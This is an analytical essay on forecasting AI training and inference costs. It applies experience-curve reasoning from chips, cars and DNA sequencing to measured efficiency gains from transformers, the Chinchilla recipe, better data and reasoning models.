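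A new chip process thus restarts the cost curve, usually from a high cost. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, explain that the company loses some of what it learned in development because part of that knowledge applies only to the plant where engineers developed the process. They also found that a new process slows learning on the older ones in the same factory because it draws engineers away to fix its faults. One process change can therefore start a new curve for one product and put a scallop in the curves of several others.

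Estimates of how much knowledge carries over from one generation of chips to the next vary a good deal. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) summarises earlier work by Irwin and Klenow on DRAM, which detected a transfer of knowledge in five of seven generations but a transfer large enough to matter in only two. The paper's own study of a hardware manufacturer over ten years found that productivity improved when the factory made several generations of its main product together, but found no significant transfer to unrelated products. *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing* (Cabral and Leiblein, 2001) found that firms were more likely to adopt a new chip process if they had experience with the generation just before it, but experience with older generations made no detectable difference.

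These results fit the idea that old experience helps only to the extent that the new process still uses it, so neither of GAO's theories is likely to be exactly right for a new generation of chips.

Past data would have helped a chip forecaster somewhat with timing, since firms planned several generations ahead, but much less with the starting cost, because the first defect counts for a new process differed substantially from factory to factory. The forecaster also could not safely reuse the old slope. Appleyard and colleagues report that yields improved faster where managers assigned more engineers to solving problems, so the rate of learning did not depend on volume alone.

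### When the product changes as well

Ford announced the Model T in October 1908 at $850. Freethink's *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T* puts that at several hundred dollars more than the price of Ford's Model N. According to *Profit from the Learning Curve*, the Model T's price was $950 in 1910, when Ford made 12,292 cars, and $270 in 1926, by which time it had made 15 million. Adjusted for inflation, the price fell from $950 to about $200, a learning rate of 14%.

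The better, more expensive cars that replaced the Model T were another step up in the price of a Ford. It is unclear whether the price of a car of fixed quality rose or fell, because the new cars could do more. An AI buyer can likewise track either the price of the best model or the price of a fixed capability.

The Model T's prices did not signal the change, but they do show that the price had little further to fall along the old curve. At a learning rate of 14%, Ford would have had to build another 15 million cars to cut the price by another $28. This does not predict when customers will prefer something else, but it means that even a modest improvement in the product could outweigh any gain likely to come from more practice.

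The cost of DNA sequencing moved in the other direction, falling suddenly. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the figures up to October 2007 are for the Sanger method, an older technique that reads long stretches of DNA, and those from January 2008 are for "second-generation" machines, which read vast numbers of short fragments in parallel. NHGRI notes that costs began to fall far faster than Moore's law from that month.

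DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the institute's data, gives a cost per genome of about $500 in 2022, after a 190,000-fold fall in two decades. That implies about $95 million in 2001. By January 2008 the cost was about $3 million, an average fall of 42% a year. At that rate it would have been about $1.7 million a year later, but it fell to about $750,000 within 2008. A forecast based only on the Sanger years would have been even further off, because the January 2008 figure already reflects the new machines.

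The new machines clearly lowered the level of cost, and for several years, until about 2012, they also made it fall faster. It is hard to tell whether the slope of the experience curve changed, because a restart of learning would also produce a steep decline that later fades, and NHGRI plots costs against time, not against the number of genomes sequenced on each kind of machine. Better machines also kept arriving, so there may have been several drops in level close together.

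Part of the change in the graph also comes from how NHGRI defines the product. Because the new machines read shorter fragments, NHGRI assumes that they must cover the genome up to 30 times, compared with six times for the Sanger method. A tenfold fall in the cost of reading a stretch of DNA therefore only halves the cost of a genome. The figures from 2008 on are also for an easier task, fitting the fragments to an existing reference genome. They leave out the cost of developing the technology and most of the later data analysis, which could grow as sequencing becomes cheaper. *Cost Categories* states all this, but a reader who sees only the graph may think that the whole fall is in the cost of one fixed product.

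The comparison with Moore's law for computer chips also deserves limited weight, because the institute that makes it treats it as informal, according to *More than Moore's Mores*, a history of the idea that sequencing resembles computing. The date of the jump is more certain than its exact size, but it marks when the institute's data switched to the new machines, which was after engineers had learned how to build them.

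### Why industry-wide curves look smooth

Many industries have smooth experience curves, even though process changes can double a plant's costs or cut a laboratory's by three quarters. *Profit from the Learning Curve* describes both patterns in oil refining. The capacity of a single cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels, grew in steps as engineers removed one bottleneck after another, while labour per barrel across the whole American industry fell fairly regularly as cumulative output grew from 1860 onwards.

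An industry's cost curve can look smooth partly because it averages many plants. If a hundred plants each halve their costs in a single month, but at different times over five years, the industry's average cost falls gradually because each plant's cut lowers it only slightly.

Another reason a curve of the lowest available cost is smooth is that it leaves out the period when a new product costs more per unit than the old one. A DRAM memory chip stores each bit in a cell with one transistor, so a 4-megabit chip has about four times as many transistors as a 1-megabit chip. Appleyard and colleagues plot prices for four generations of DRAM, and each generation has its own steep decline. Suppose the 4-megabit chip appears at $120 while the 1-megabit chip sells for $10. A transistor in the new chip then costs three times as much as one in the old chip. If the old chip stays at $10, the new one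 becomes the cheaper way to buy transistors once its price falls below $40. A graph of the lowest price per transistor switches to the new chip only at that point.

Industry-wide curves of this sort join the cheapest stretches of many separate curves. In an example with three successive processes, each makes 64 units at a learning rate of 20%, and the second and third each start at twice the cost the previous one had reached. The old process keeps running until the new one is cheaper.

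| Process | First unit | Unit 64 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 26.2 |
| B | 52.4 | 13.7 |
| C | 27.5 | 7.2 |

The plant's accountants twice see the cost jump to double the old level when a new process starts. An analyst who records only the lowest cost reached with each process sees 26.2, 13.7 and 7.2, a fall of 48% each time. If the processes arrive at regular intervals, these points lie on a straight line against time on a logarithmic cost scale, as in the generalised Moore's law, and neither jump is visible.

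Some resets remain visible in a lowest-cost or average-cost curve. The lowest-cost curve omits the early period when a new process is more expensive, but it shows a sudden fall if the new process is much cheaper as soon as it enters the data. An average-cost curve also shows a sudden fall if most producers switch at about the same time, which is why the change in sequencing costs is so clear even though NHGRI's figures cover several centres. Resets disappear if the new process starts out more expensive, spreads slowly or has a small effect compared with the usual decline.

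### Reading a curve of the best AI models

Graphs of the best AI models are built in the same way. A graph of the highest benchmark score at each date leaves out every model that fell short of the record, and a graph of the fixed-capability price leaves out every model that cost more than the cheapest one that qualified. A new architecture that starts out worse or more expensive than a well-tuned older one therefore appears on neither graph until it overtakes the older one. By then, its developers may already have been improving it for years.

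So a straight line on such a graph is poor evidence that AI developers have stayed on one experience curve. They may have gone through several resets, each starting a new curve at about the point where cost declines on the previous one were slowing. The graph also cannot show a rise in cost at the start of a new method, because the lowest price recorded so far never goes up.

The choice of curve also changes the forecast. In the example above, a forecaster who believes that process C will stay in use expects its cost to fall from 7.2 to 5.8 over the next 64 units, which is one doubling. A forecaster who extends the line through all three processes expects 3.8. The second forecaster expects a lower cost only because they assume that a process D will arrive on schedule and be as good an improvement as B and C were. Anyone who extends a trend in the best AI models makes the same assumption about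 new methods, often without saying so. Tests of Wright's law on past data mostly use industry-wide series, so their results also describe curves that join several processes.

Keeping a separate series for each method avoids some of these problems. Each series should start with the first known model that used the method, count experience from that model on, and include models that were too expensive or too weak to set a record. A forecaster can then see a new method approaching the old one before it overtakes, and can check whether an apparent change of slope is only the start of a new curve.

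This is difficult for AI because there are few data points. Lockheed had figures for 250 airplanes and the chip makers had monthly yields, but an AI developer may release only a few models with a given method before changing it again. In the example with a 20% learning rate, the first unit after the change costs 32 whether learning continues or restarts. The second costs about 31 if learning continues and 26 if it restarts. If unrelated differences between two AI models can easily change the cost by a fifth, the second model isn't enough to show whether learning has restarted, and a forecast at that stage should include both possibilities.

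## Measuring what new architectures and training recipes did to training costs

AI researchers can compare an old method with a new one directly, without waiting for a change in the cost trend, because they can still run both. Nobody can rebuild Lockheed's assembly line to see what an L-1011 would cost there today, but anyone with suitable chips can train an LSTM and a modern transformer on the same text and count how many operations each needs to reach the same result. Such experiments are affordable only for small models, though, so estimates for large models rely on extrapolation.

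### The gain as a function of compute

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute an old method needs to match a new one. If a transformer reaches a certain prediction error with 10^18 FLOP and an LSTM needs 2 × 10^19, the gain is 20. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure from a single number to a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) does as well as the old method with compute C.

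Scaling laws determine the shape of this function. A language model's prediction error, called its loss, has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Suppose the loss above the floor is A · C^(−a) under the old method and B · C^(−a′) under the new one. The definition then requires

A · C^(−a) = B · (C/f)^(−a′)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/a′) · C^(1 − a/a′)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If a′ is larger than a, loss falls more steeply under the new method and the gain is scale-dependent, growing with compute. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a = 0.067 for LSTMs and a′ = 0.093 for a modern transformer. The gain therefore grows as C^0.28, and 1,000 times more compute raises it about 6.9-fold. This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the exponents. If a were 0.080, the same increase in compute would raise the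 gain only 2.6-fold.

C in this formula is the old method's compute, but nobody trains giant LSTMs. Developers use the new method's compute, and when the gain is measured against that, the same pair of lines gives an exponent of a′/a − 1, or 0.39. A transformer trained with 1,000 times more compute therefore has a gain about 15 times larger.

Switching to a method with a steeper scaling law cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed target once, by a larger factor for harder targets. The formula doesn't imply that the compute keeps falling afterwards, so a steeper scaling law does not by itself mean faster learning along an experience curve. The gain looks like a change of slope only if we track the newest models, because each year's models use more compute and so gain more from the new method. A reset with a new slope would also require developers to improve the new method at a different pace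 from the old one, which we can't infer from f(C).

### LSTMs against transformers

The researchers trained tiny models on the same collection of web text. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. The final runs took three days on eight chips. For each architecture, the researchers trained models of many sizes, picked the lowest loss at each amount of compute and fitted a power law to those points.

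The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. The gap widens because, under the fitted exponents, going from the first target to the second takes about 27 times as much compute with a transformer and about 98 times as much with an LSTM.

Most other changes had small effects that did not grow. To measure them, the researchers ran ablations, in which they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and checked how much more compute it then needed. The transformer needed 1.87 times as much compute when the step that rescales its internal numbers came later in each layer, as it did in older designs. It needed 1.67 times as much with an older optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, 1.44 times as much with an older way of encoding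 word order, and 1.17 times as much with an older activation function. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

These factors do not multiply. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicts that the modern transformer should beat the LSTM by a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. For the changes made to transformers since 2017, multiplication predicts 3.55 and the experiment gave 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that taking out one component at a time exaggerates what each contributed, because the other parts do not suit the older component that replaces it. A Model T engine, for example, would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. A forecaster who multiplies the gains claimed in many papers will overestimate the combined gain in the same way.

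The early-style transformer, with older components restored, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. With this difference, 1,000 times more compute raises the efficiency gain from the modern components by only about a third. The components tested are therefore small improvements that are close to pure steps. Six years of work on these parts of the transformer yielded a third more efficiency at this scale, which is weak evidence on the pace of learning after the switch. The ablations may have left out larger improvements.

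### The Chinchilla correction

The second large change was to the training recipe, not the architecture. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that developers should use most of any extra compute to make the model bigger. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and training tokens should grow at roughly the same rate, and engineers named the new rule after their model, Chinchilla. Later work traced the error in Kaplan's rule to experiments on small models, an incomplete count of parameters and a fixed setting for the start of training.

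The DeepMind formula for loss shows what the error cost:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the formula's optimum is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The larger model has too little text to learn from, so the last term stays high.

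Gundlach and colleagues turned this into a gain for each amount of compute, on the assumption that the DeepMind formula is correct. Their equation gives these values:

| Compute spent under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The gain shrinks to nothing near 10^19 FLOP, where Kaplan's rule gives nearly the best split between parameters and data, and then grows again. A single change of exponent can't produce that pattern, because under Kaplan's rule the parameter term of the loss falls quickly and the data term slowly, and the sum of two power laws with different exponents is not a power law. The gain settles into steady growth, roughly in proportion to the square root of compute, only at very large scales, where the shortage of data accounts for almost all the excess loss.

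The shape also suggests why the mistake lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post by a self-described non-expert, argues that the mistake cost little until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs. Its actual cost is uncertain because outsiders do not know which rule most developers followed. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) separately calculates the saving as a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of the time, which agrees with the 3.7 in the table.

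### From small experiments to a 3,360-fold gain

The fitted lines, extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, give a gain of 352 for the move from LSTMs to transformers trained by Kaplan's rule. The Chinchilla correction adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6, including an estimated factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. These models are split into many parts and use only a few of them for each token, while a "dense" model uses all of its parameters every time. The combined gain is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it.

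The older figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the period this comes to a factor of about 22,000, which is 6.5 times the newer result. Some of the gap could come from better data, improved tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), many small innovations that nobody has tested, or an error in the extrapolation.

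The experiments cover roughly 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, so the fitted lines extend about five orders of magnitude past the data. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP the same, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The statistical error of the fit is much smaller than that range. The larger risk is that the LSTMs were poorly tuned. Engineers spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so a better recipe for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

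According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an earlier version of the paper gave a higher estimate of 21,400, very close to the 22,000 it was meant to explain. Part of the drop since then comes from ending the calculation at a smaller amount of compute, since the earlier total ran to about 10^23 FLOP. The earlier match with another study was not strong evidence for the estimate, because a modest change in one exponent can change the result tenfold.

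The estimate for 2017 is more reliable because the extrapolation is shorter. At that year's levels of compute, the lines put the transformer's gain at about 77-fold. Two other approaches also put it in the tens. Ho and colleagues' statistical method attributes a factor of 60 to the transformer, and a third study, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, gives 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP.

### What a yearly rate compares

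Ho and colleagues did not train old and new models side by side. They fitted a scaling law in which each year makes parameters and data more effective by a constant percentage, whatever the size of the model:

N_eff = N · e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year and α′ is the rate of improvement. A similar equation applies to data. This form resembles the generalised Moore's law and has the same weakness, which Sahal's identity exposes. If nothing improves after the transformer but the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, the measured gain still grows exponentially with time, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as a power of compute. Fitting an equation with a yearly rate would then show steady algorithmic progress.

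Ho and colleagues tested versions of their equation in which the exponents could change. These versions predicted held-out results nearly as well (R² of 0.88 to 0.91) as the one they chose (about 0.91). The historical data are therefore a poor guide to whether progress changed the exponents.

The rate also depends on which older models the analyst uses as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their compute-equivalent gain grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 when measured against dense transformers. A developer who already uses dense transformers would therefore halve training compute only once, and the 63% rate would not help them predict their next training cost.

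The estimate of zero progress depends on the gain from mixture-of-experts being constant, and it may not be. Forethought cites two papers that find the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since the larger gain is at the smaller budget. But if either is roughly right, Gundlach and colleagues understate the gain from the most important change to the architecture since 2017, and progress measured against dense transformers would be well above zero.

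Parker Whitfill, an economist, has raised a different objection to the estimate from Ho and colleagues. Their equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, but some are ahead, and those with better methods may also have more compute. The regression can then misattribute the effect of one to the other. In a review of the evidence for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of the criticised paper, calls the objection potentially devastating and says that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The bias could also make the estimate too low. Side-by-side experiments avoid this problem, which is their main advantage over the historical record.

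### Whether progress comes in rare jumps

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. If they are right, assuming a steady rate of improvement is a poor way to forecast training costs, and most of the uncertainty is about whether a new architecture will have an effect comparable to the transformer's.

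The paper's own figures only partly support calling the 3,360-fold gain a jump. On a log scale, roughly half of the gain is the 77-fold advantage that transformers already had at 2017 levels of compute. Almost a fifth comes from the growth of that advantage from 77-fold to 352-fold as developers trained bigger models. The Chinchilla correction contributes about a sixth, and the remaining changes about an eighth. So about two thirds of the total fits the description of a jump, while the growth from 77-fold to 352-fold would appear as a gradual increase in a yearly series.

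The gains from the two "jumps" also depended on a long series of small improvements. Very large training runs can fail in many ways, such as numbers inside the model growing out of control, memory running out, or thousands of chips sitting idle while they wait for one another. Fixes for these problems barely register as compute-equivalent gains at small scale, but without them nobody could have trained the large models in which the transformer's advantage is greatest.

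The ablations also have a selection effect, because they cover only a few well-known components. A thousand improvements of 1% each would multiply to a factor of more than 20,000 if they combined fully, and an experiment of this design would detect none of them. The finding that gains combine poorly makes such an extreme case less likely, but a milder version could explain some of the remaining factor of 6.5.

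The two big changes' share of the gain also varies with scale. At 10^16 FLOP the total gain may be only about 20-fold, and near 10^19 FLOP the Chinchilla correction contributes almost nothing. Using the paper's earlier figures, Forethought calculates that if training compute had stopped growing at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. Most of that gain would still have come from the transformer. The evidence so far firmly supports one very large jump in architecture, but not a general rule about jumps. One or two such changes in eleven years, whatever their size, are too few to estimate how often they occur.

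### Data against model recipes

Because Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, their experiments cannot detect improvements in the text. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested for those improvements in September 2026. For each of seven years, they took a published model recipe and a public data set. The 2019 pair was GPT-2 and a collection of web pages linked on Reddit, and the 2025 pair was OLMo-2 and a heavily filtered web collection. Patel and Han then trained models using old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. Loss on different texts is not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

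At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data produced a 12.0-fold gain, or 1.51-fold per year, and six years of better recipes produced a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24-fold per year. On a log scale, data account for about two thirds of the combined gain.

Patel and Han report that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But multiplying the separate improvements in compute, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44, while the joint improvement they measured was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Effects that add up in benchmark points don't necessarily multiply in compute, because the score does not rise evenly with the logarithm of compute. As with the ablations, the joint measurement, 15, is the better figure for the two together.

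GPT-2 is already a transformer, so this result is consistent with the transformer's importance. But it weakens the idea that little happens between changes of architecture. Data improved over several rounds of collecting and filtering, though it got worse in some years. The Pile, a 2020 collection, scored worse than its predecessor, probably because it added patents, legal opinions and computer code that the benchmarks do not test.

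The size of the data gain may not carry over to large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from careful selection, while large models can absorb poorer text and need far more text overall. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps at small scale but eventually does harm as compute grows. If that holds generally, the gain from data filtering shrinks with scale, whereas the transformer's grows. The experiment also left out text written by paid experts or generated by other models, which developers now use heavily.

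The cost of matching GPT-2 gives a rough check based on real prices. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and in 2026 a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a split into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from running the hardware more efficiently and 8-fold from better data. Only the total is measured, and the split is a guess made to fit it. The total covers every cause of falling cost, none of which was a change of architecture as large as the transformer. Excluding the suggested 6-fold from cheaper hardware, the fall is about 1.9-fold a year.

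### Current yearly rates

Estimates based on recent models and harder benchmarks are much higher than any of these. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score and related it to training compute F:

capability = k · log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute with an unchanged recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average estimate of 0.168 for k. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell about 6-fold a year. Among models with the best recipes for their time, which are not always the most capable, it fell 9-fold a year.

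The result depends on k, and twelve models from one company are weak evidence for its value. The Llama 2 models alone give a 4-fold yearly fall, the Llama 3.1 models give a 20-fold fall, and the full range is from 1 to 50. The equation also assumes that k is constant, which excludes gains that depend on scale. The paper acknowledges this and explains that there were too few data to let k vary.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes each level of a combined benchmark score, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through them. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by the median line, and about 60-fold a year by an average weighted by the author's judgement.

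The median is more believable than the weighted average. The individual lines fall by anywhere from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and the steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, and the full version of the post acknowledges that discoveries made that week don't explain the tenfold difference. Leaving out Grok 3 and one other expensive model lowers the weighted average to 44 but leaves the median at 16. MIRI's overall estimate for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

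| Study | What it compares | Period | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, published models | 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated from experiments, against LSTMs | 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, experiments at up to 10^19 FLOP | 2019 to 2025 | 1.6× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score, most capable models | Up to 2025 | 6× |
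| MIRI | Cheapest training run to reach a score | 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× |

The top three rows cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The last two rows use benchmarks whose scores also depend on post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. These rows cover more of what developers improved, but developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which inflates the measured gain.

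MIRI's rate applies to catching up with a capability that already exists. Once one developer has built a model with some capability, others can train smaller models on its answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the original. A company matching last year's best model can rely on such savings, but a company training the first model at a new level has no better model to copy, so a rate of 16 or more would be far too optimistic for it.

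In his review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is a 10-fold efficiency gain a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He notes that this rate is hard to believe because it implies a million-fold difference in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. Better data and scale-dependent gains probably explain much of that difference, though he doubts that they fully account for it. For forecasting the cost of training a frontier model, a central rate of a few-fold a year with a very wide interval is easier to defend than any single row of the table.

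Some of the fastest measured savings in training compute come partly from shifting compute from training to use. MIRI's method scores reasoning models at their highest effort and counts only training compute, most of which goes to pre-training. When a small reasoning model matches a larger, older one by writing a much longer answer, the method counts the reduction in training compute but leaves out the extra compute that users pay for with each question.

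## Measuring what reasoning training did to the cost of answers

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning training adds little to the cost of making a model but much more to the cost of each answer, because the model writes far more before it replies. The change is a good test case for a reset because it moved spending from training to use, and developers have since had two years to bring the cost of answers down.

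### How the training lengthens answers

Developers train an ordinary language model with reinforcement learning on a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. The score usually depends only on the final answer. Attempts that split the problem into steps, check the results and go back after a mistake succeed more often, so training makes them more common. These attempts are also longer, so after many rounds the model produces longer answers by default, even if no rule rewards length.

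Longer outputs help because a model does only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a problem takes more steps than the model can do in one token, it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that more reinforcement learning does not seem to increase the number of steps a model can do per token, so harder problems generally need longer outputs.

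Suppose a provider charges $10 per million output tokens. An answer of 500 tokens costs half a cent. If reasoning training lengthens the answer to 15,000 tokens, it costs 15 cents at the same price per token.

Some of that extra length is waste. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 consistently used more tokens at high effort than at medium effort to reach the same answers. Wrong answers also tended to be longer than right ones, and so to cost the buyer more.

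### The tenfold estimate

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to express the benefit of reasoning as a compute-equivalent gain. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), they first fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of one developer's models. They then took a reasoning model's score, read off how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match it, and divided by the compute of the model it probably started from. With a standard S-curve, the calculation is

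logit(score) = α + β · log(C)

gain = C(reasoning model's score) / C(base model)

On GPQA Diamond, o1 at high effort had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Other pairs of models and two mathematics benchmarks gave broadly similar results. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ran from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think that reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to training compute.

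The method is sensitive to small differences between high scores. If ten times more compute raises the logit by 1, a rise from 50% to 73% implies a tenfold gain, and a rise from 95% to 98% implies nearly as much. A few questions that leaked into the training data could therefore change the estimate a lot. The pairing of models is also partly guesswork. The Claude estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, but Anthropic may have made other improvements between the two.

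Another bias probably makes the estimate too low. Newer models in a family usually have better recipes as well as more compute, and the fitted curve attributes the gains from both to compute. It therefore overstates the benefit of pre-training compute and understates how much would be needed to match the reasoning model.

Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning was plausibly a larger improvement than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave a 77-fold gain at 2017 levels of compute, which is evidence against this, but their estimate is based on how well models predict text, not how well they answer questions. The benefit of reasoning also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement. Most benchmarks also have short, checkable answers, which suit this kind of training.

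The tenfold figure counts only training compute, so it leaves out the cost of generating answers, which is the largest omission for a cost forecast. In Epoch AI's test runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with its "extended thinking" mode off, and turning the mode on multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. Together these figures imply that its answers with the mode on were 20 to 60 times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Ho and Berg attribute about half the gain to reasoning training and half to extended thinking, but the gain from reasoning training also came with longer answers.

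### Paying once or paying for every answer

A model's total cost over its life is T + Q · c, where T is the cost of training, Q is the number of answers and c is the cost of each. If one method costs more to train and less to use than another, the two cost the same when

Q = (T₁ − T₂) / (c₂ − c₁)

Take Ho and Berg's central estimate at face value, and suppose that an ordinary model costs $50 million to train and half a cent per answer. Its developer could get the same improvement in two ways:

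| | Training | Each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more pre-training | $500 million | 1.6 cents |
| Reasoning training | $60 million | 15 cents |

The first model's answers cost more than half a cent because, under the Chinchilla rule, ten times more compute goes with about 3.2 times more parameters. The second model's answers are 30 times as long. The models differ by $440 million in training cost and 13.4 cents in cost per answer, so the break-even point is about 3.3 billion answers. A service with 10 million queries a day would reach it in eleven months, and one with 100 million would reach it in 33 days.

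On these figures, a very popular service should spend more on pre-training, but a developer can also reserve long reasoning for hard questions. If a tenth of queries need it and the rest get short answers, the average cost falls to about 2 cents, and the break-even point rises above 100 billion answers. Applying reasoning training to a smaller model can also make each token cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model.

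Falling inference costs can also delay or prevent the payback from extra pre-training. Suppose the service always uses long working, its number of queries stays constant, and both costs per answer fall tenfold a year. The total extra spending on long answers can then never exceed 43% (1/ln 10) of one year's extra spending at the initial rate. With 10 million queries a day, that limit is about $210 million, so the extra $440 million of pre-training would never pay for itself. With 100 million queries a day, it would pay for itself in 37 days, compared with 33 if costs stayed constant. If the number of queries grows as fast as the cost per answer falls, the total extra spending has no limit.

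### Whether the extra cost lasts

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the move to reasoning has imposed a lasting cost on AI. As Epoch AI summarises his argument, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, so developers must pay for more inference to get the benefit. They can spread the cost of training over more users, but not the cost of this extra inference. Ord also estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times more inference.

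He got the second figure from two graphs in OpenAI's announcement of o1, which show the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. On the inference graph, 100 times more compute raises the score from about 20% to about 80%. On the training graph, 100 times more reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to about 66%. The training line is roughly half as steep, so the same 60-point gain would take four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, instead of two in inference compute.

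This estimate depends heavily on rounding. At 33 points for each hundredfold increase, the 60-point gain takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times more training. If the true figure were 40 points, it would take 1,000 times more. Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that each line has few points. Ord found comparable results for o3 and GPT-5, but those comparisons also rely on outside guesses about compute.

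A better training algorithm could change the slope. Epoch AI points to a study in which a newer reinforcement-learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, a common older method. If OpenAI doubled the slope for o1, about 66 times more training would match 100 times more inference. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that the slope can vary. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at first, when it was a small part of the training cost.

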